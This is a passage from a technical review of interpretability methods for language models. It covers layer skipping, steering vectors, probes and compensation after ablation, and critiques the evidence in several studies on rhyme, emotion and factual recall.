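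This suggests one main division near the middle of the network. Earlier layers build information that other layers and positions reuse, while later layers mostly adjust the current prediction. If so, information for later tokens would settle around mid-depth, well before the current prediction does.

Csordás and colleagues find that nearly all layers matter for the output, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding that models tolerate layer deletions. Much of the difference probably comes from how the effects are measured. Csordás and colleagues take the largest change over positions and prompts, so a layer that matters for one token in a thousand counts as important, even though its effect would barely change an average over ordinary text. They also chose maths because previous studies had found it unusually sensitive to missing layers.

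They found no sign that harder maths problems, or questions with more reasoning steps, made the model rely on deeper layers. In Pythia 12B, by contrast, prediction depth was linked to difficulty, but prediction depth does not measure which layers affect later positions.

*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found that skipping early layers also usually disturbs later computation more in protein language models, which process sequences of amino acids. In ESM3, however, skipping layers in the first half had relatively little effect, and all the models that do not generate sequences from left to right had a second insensitive region among the early layers.

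### Skipping layers while a model writes rhymes

A small experiment on poetry shows why controls matter. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) argues that transformers commit to some decisions early and that no later layer corrects them. As part of the evidence, Jacopin skipped groups of layers in the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B and counted how many of ten couplets rhymed.

| Layers skipped | Couplets that rhymed |
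|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 |
| 5–9 | 7 of 10 |
| 22–25 | 0 of 10 |
| 24–25 | 8 of 10 |

Jacopin concludes that layers 22–25 are necessary for committing to a rhyme. The comparison with the intact model is very weak evidence for this, because a model that still rhymed 20% of the time would produce no rhymes in ten attempts about 11% of the time. Jacopin's own 95% interval for the observed rate of zero extends to 26%, which includes the intact model's rate.

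The contrast with skipping only layers 24 and 25 is much stronger, since a difference between 8 and 0 out of 10 is very unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.0007 by Fisher's exact test). So when layers 24 and 25 are already skipped, skipping 22 and 23 as well stops the model from rhyming.

Skipping these layers may also stop the model from writing sensible lines. Jacopin reports no measure of general damage for these skips, and a garbled line would not rhyme either. Skipping five early layers left seven rhymes, so the number of skipped layers does not fully explain the result, but skipping early layers and skipping late ones may cause different amounts of damage. Skipping layers 18–21, and checking grammar and perplexity each time, would help to show whether the model loses rhyme specifically or writes worse in general. Jacopin did not test layers 10–16 or 17–21 separately and calls the division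 into stages preliminary.

#### Can a late layer still change the word?

Jacopin also tested the claim that the commitment is irrevocable. Jacopin first used sparse features to push Gemma towards "around", which gave that word a probability of 45.7%, and then added a feature for "back" in layers 23–25. Even at twice the strength, "back" reached only 0.001%, and "around" rose to 50.9%.

But the push towards "around" also continued through layers 22–25, so "back" had to overcome a new intervention at every layer, not just an earlier decision. Another of Jacopin's experiments showed that the output could still change at layer 25, the last layer. After the competing rhyme group was suppressed, adding a feature there raised the probability of "black" to 0.52.

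Jacopin tested factual recall by patching the subject of a sentence in the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B. This changed 22.5% of answers at layers 0–3, 17.6% at layers 8–11 and none of 596 at layers 12–15. Jacopin takes this to mean that the answer is fixed by layer 12. A simpler reading is that the final position no longer takes information from the subject by then. That would leave open whether the answer at the final position can still change.

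A revision in July 2026 narrowed the paper's claims. In these models, interventions changed the rhyme at the last token of the prompt but had no effect at the line break, where earlier work on Claude had found planning. Jacopin now treats the idea that commitment needs more than 16 layers as a hypothesis.

### Four measures and four layers in one model

Wang and colleagues come closer to the full protocol. They set their criteria in advance, steered at all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, compared the results with random directions and checked for general damage. Their measures give four different layers for emotion:

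| Measure | Layer (0–27) |
|---|---|
| Steering changes the emotion of the text most | 19 |
| Probe accuracy reaches 95% of its peak | 20 |
| The emotion word enters the logit lens's top 50 (median) | 23 |
| Probe accuracy peaks | 27 |

For the probe, Wang and colleagues used 375 texts, recordings and images expressing five emotions. They trained it on recordings or images and tested it on text. For steering, they took the average difference between states for an emotion and neutral states, removed the two directions in which all the states varied most, and scaled the result to a vector $v$ of length 1. They then added it in proportion to the length of the current state:

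$$h_L \leftarrow h_L + 0.12\,\|h_L\|\,v.$$

A separate classifier rated the emotion of the generated text.

Steering at layer 27 raised the classifier's probability of joy by only 0.02, the same as a random direction did. This is less surprising than it sounds. Layer 27 is the last layer, so no later layer can respond to the added vector, and it can only shift the logits directly. Steering needs a layer where the model already represents the emotion and enough layers remain to act on it. Wang and colleagues express this as

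$$\text{effect}(L)\propto\max(0,\,a_L-\theta)\times\max(0,\,L_{\max}-L-\tau),$$

where $a_L$ is probe accuracy, $L_{\max}$ is the last layer, and $\theta$ and $\tau$ are thresholds. The formula predicts the best steering layer exactly in Qwen and within one layer in Phi-4-Multimodal. However, Wang and colleagues chose both thresholds separately for each model to fit that layer, so these successes are weak evidence. In MiniCPM-o-4.5 it misses by nine layers.

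The order of the first few layers is also uncertain. The best steering layer was 18 at a lower strength and 20 at the strength shown above. By emotion, it was 17 for anger, 18 for joy and 20 for sadness. Layers 19 and 20 are therefore indistinguishable in practice. One criterion set in advance required steering to peak within four layers of the emotion word's entry into the top 50. A peak at layer 19 met this criterion, but a peak at layer 18 would not have. The gap between the steering peak and the probe's peak is much more certain.

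Wang and colleagues report that steering in the middle layers is 26 times as effective as steering at layer 27, but they compare an injection at four layers (10, 14, 18 and 22) with an injection at one. Injecting at layer 18 alone raised joy by 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27. Even that ratio is unstable, because the effect at layer 27 is indistinguishable from zero.

Steering towards joy raised perplexity noticeably, from 5.6 to 8.4, although another model rated the text as almost equally fluent. Accuracy on maths problems went from 16% to 18%, but it started so low that it could not have fallen far.

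In Phi-4-Multimodal, steering worked best at layer 15 of 32 and the probe at layer 25. The order was reversed in MiniCPM, where the probe peaked at layer 10 of 36 and steering at layer 19. Even the four-layer injection had no detectable effect in MiniCPM. The depth of effective steering ranges from 48% to 74% of the way through only three models, although Wang and colleagues call it an architectural invariant. A probe is still a reasonable way to choose a layer for monitoring, but choosing one for changing behaviour requires a steering test on the model in question.

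### When later layers compensate

A failed intervention can also be misleading, because later layers may make up for what the researcher removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the leading token. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the first finding to single attention heads on general text, and found the compensation incomplete and noisy.

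Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts that compensate for an ablation are already active in the intact model, where they partly cancel the effect of the part that the researcher removes, rather than switching on after the damage. Suppose a neuron at layer 8 adds 5 to the gap between the correct and wrong logits, a neuron at layer 10 responds by subtracting 2, and everything else adds 1, so the gap is 4. Without the layer-8 signal, the layer-10 neuron contributes 0 and the gap falls to 1. The ablation reduces the gap by only 3, although the layer-8 neuron was contributing 5.

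In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answering true-or-false questions, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal of the one or two neurons that carried just over half of each verdict, and measured the contribution of 81 later directions. For 68 of these, the contribution changed roughly in proportion to the signal, with 52 opposing it and 16 reinforcing it. The contribution of a backup that switches on only after damage would have stayed flat until the signal fell below some level. The evidence covers one task at one token position, plus a check on a known circuit in GPT-2 small. The tested directions all had a visible link to words about truth or falsity.

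The same study explains why different ablations can disagree. Ahmad and colleagues place each one on a scale where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal of the opposite answer. For an activation replaced by the value $v$, the position is

$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a},$$

where $a$ is the neuron's activation on the prompt, $a'$ is its activation on a matching prompt with the opposite answer, and $m$ is the midpoint of the two. If a neuron has activation 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart, setting it to 4 gives 0 for both. Setting it to zero gives −2 on the true statement, which overshoots the opposite answer. On the false statement it gives +2, which doubles the signal it was meant to remove. Deleting an entire layer does this to thousands of neurons at once, with a different dose for each.

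A small effect from deleting a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer is unimportant. One remedy is to vary the signal in steps between the values it takes on natural prompts. Another is to stop later layers from passing on their responses to the change. Csordás and colleagues did this in a separate test, subtracting one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer in turn without letting the change spread further. If the candidate layer has a large effect in that test but a small one after ordinary deletion, compensation is a likely reason. If both effects are small, the evidence that the layer is unimportant is much stronger.
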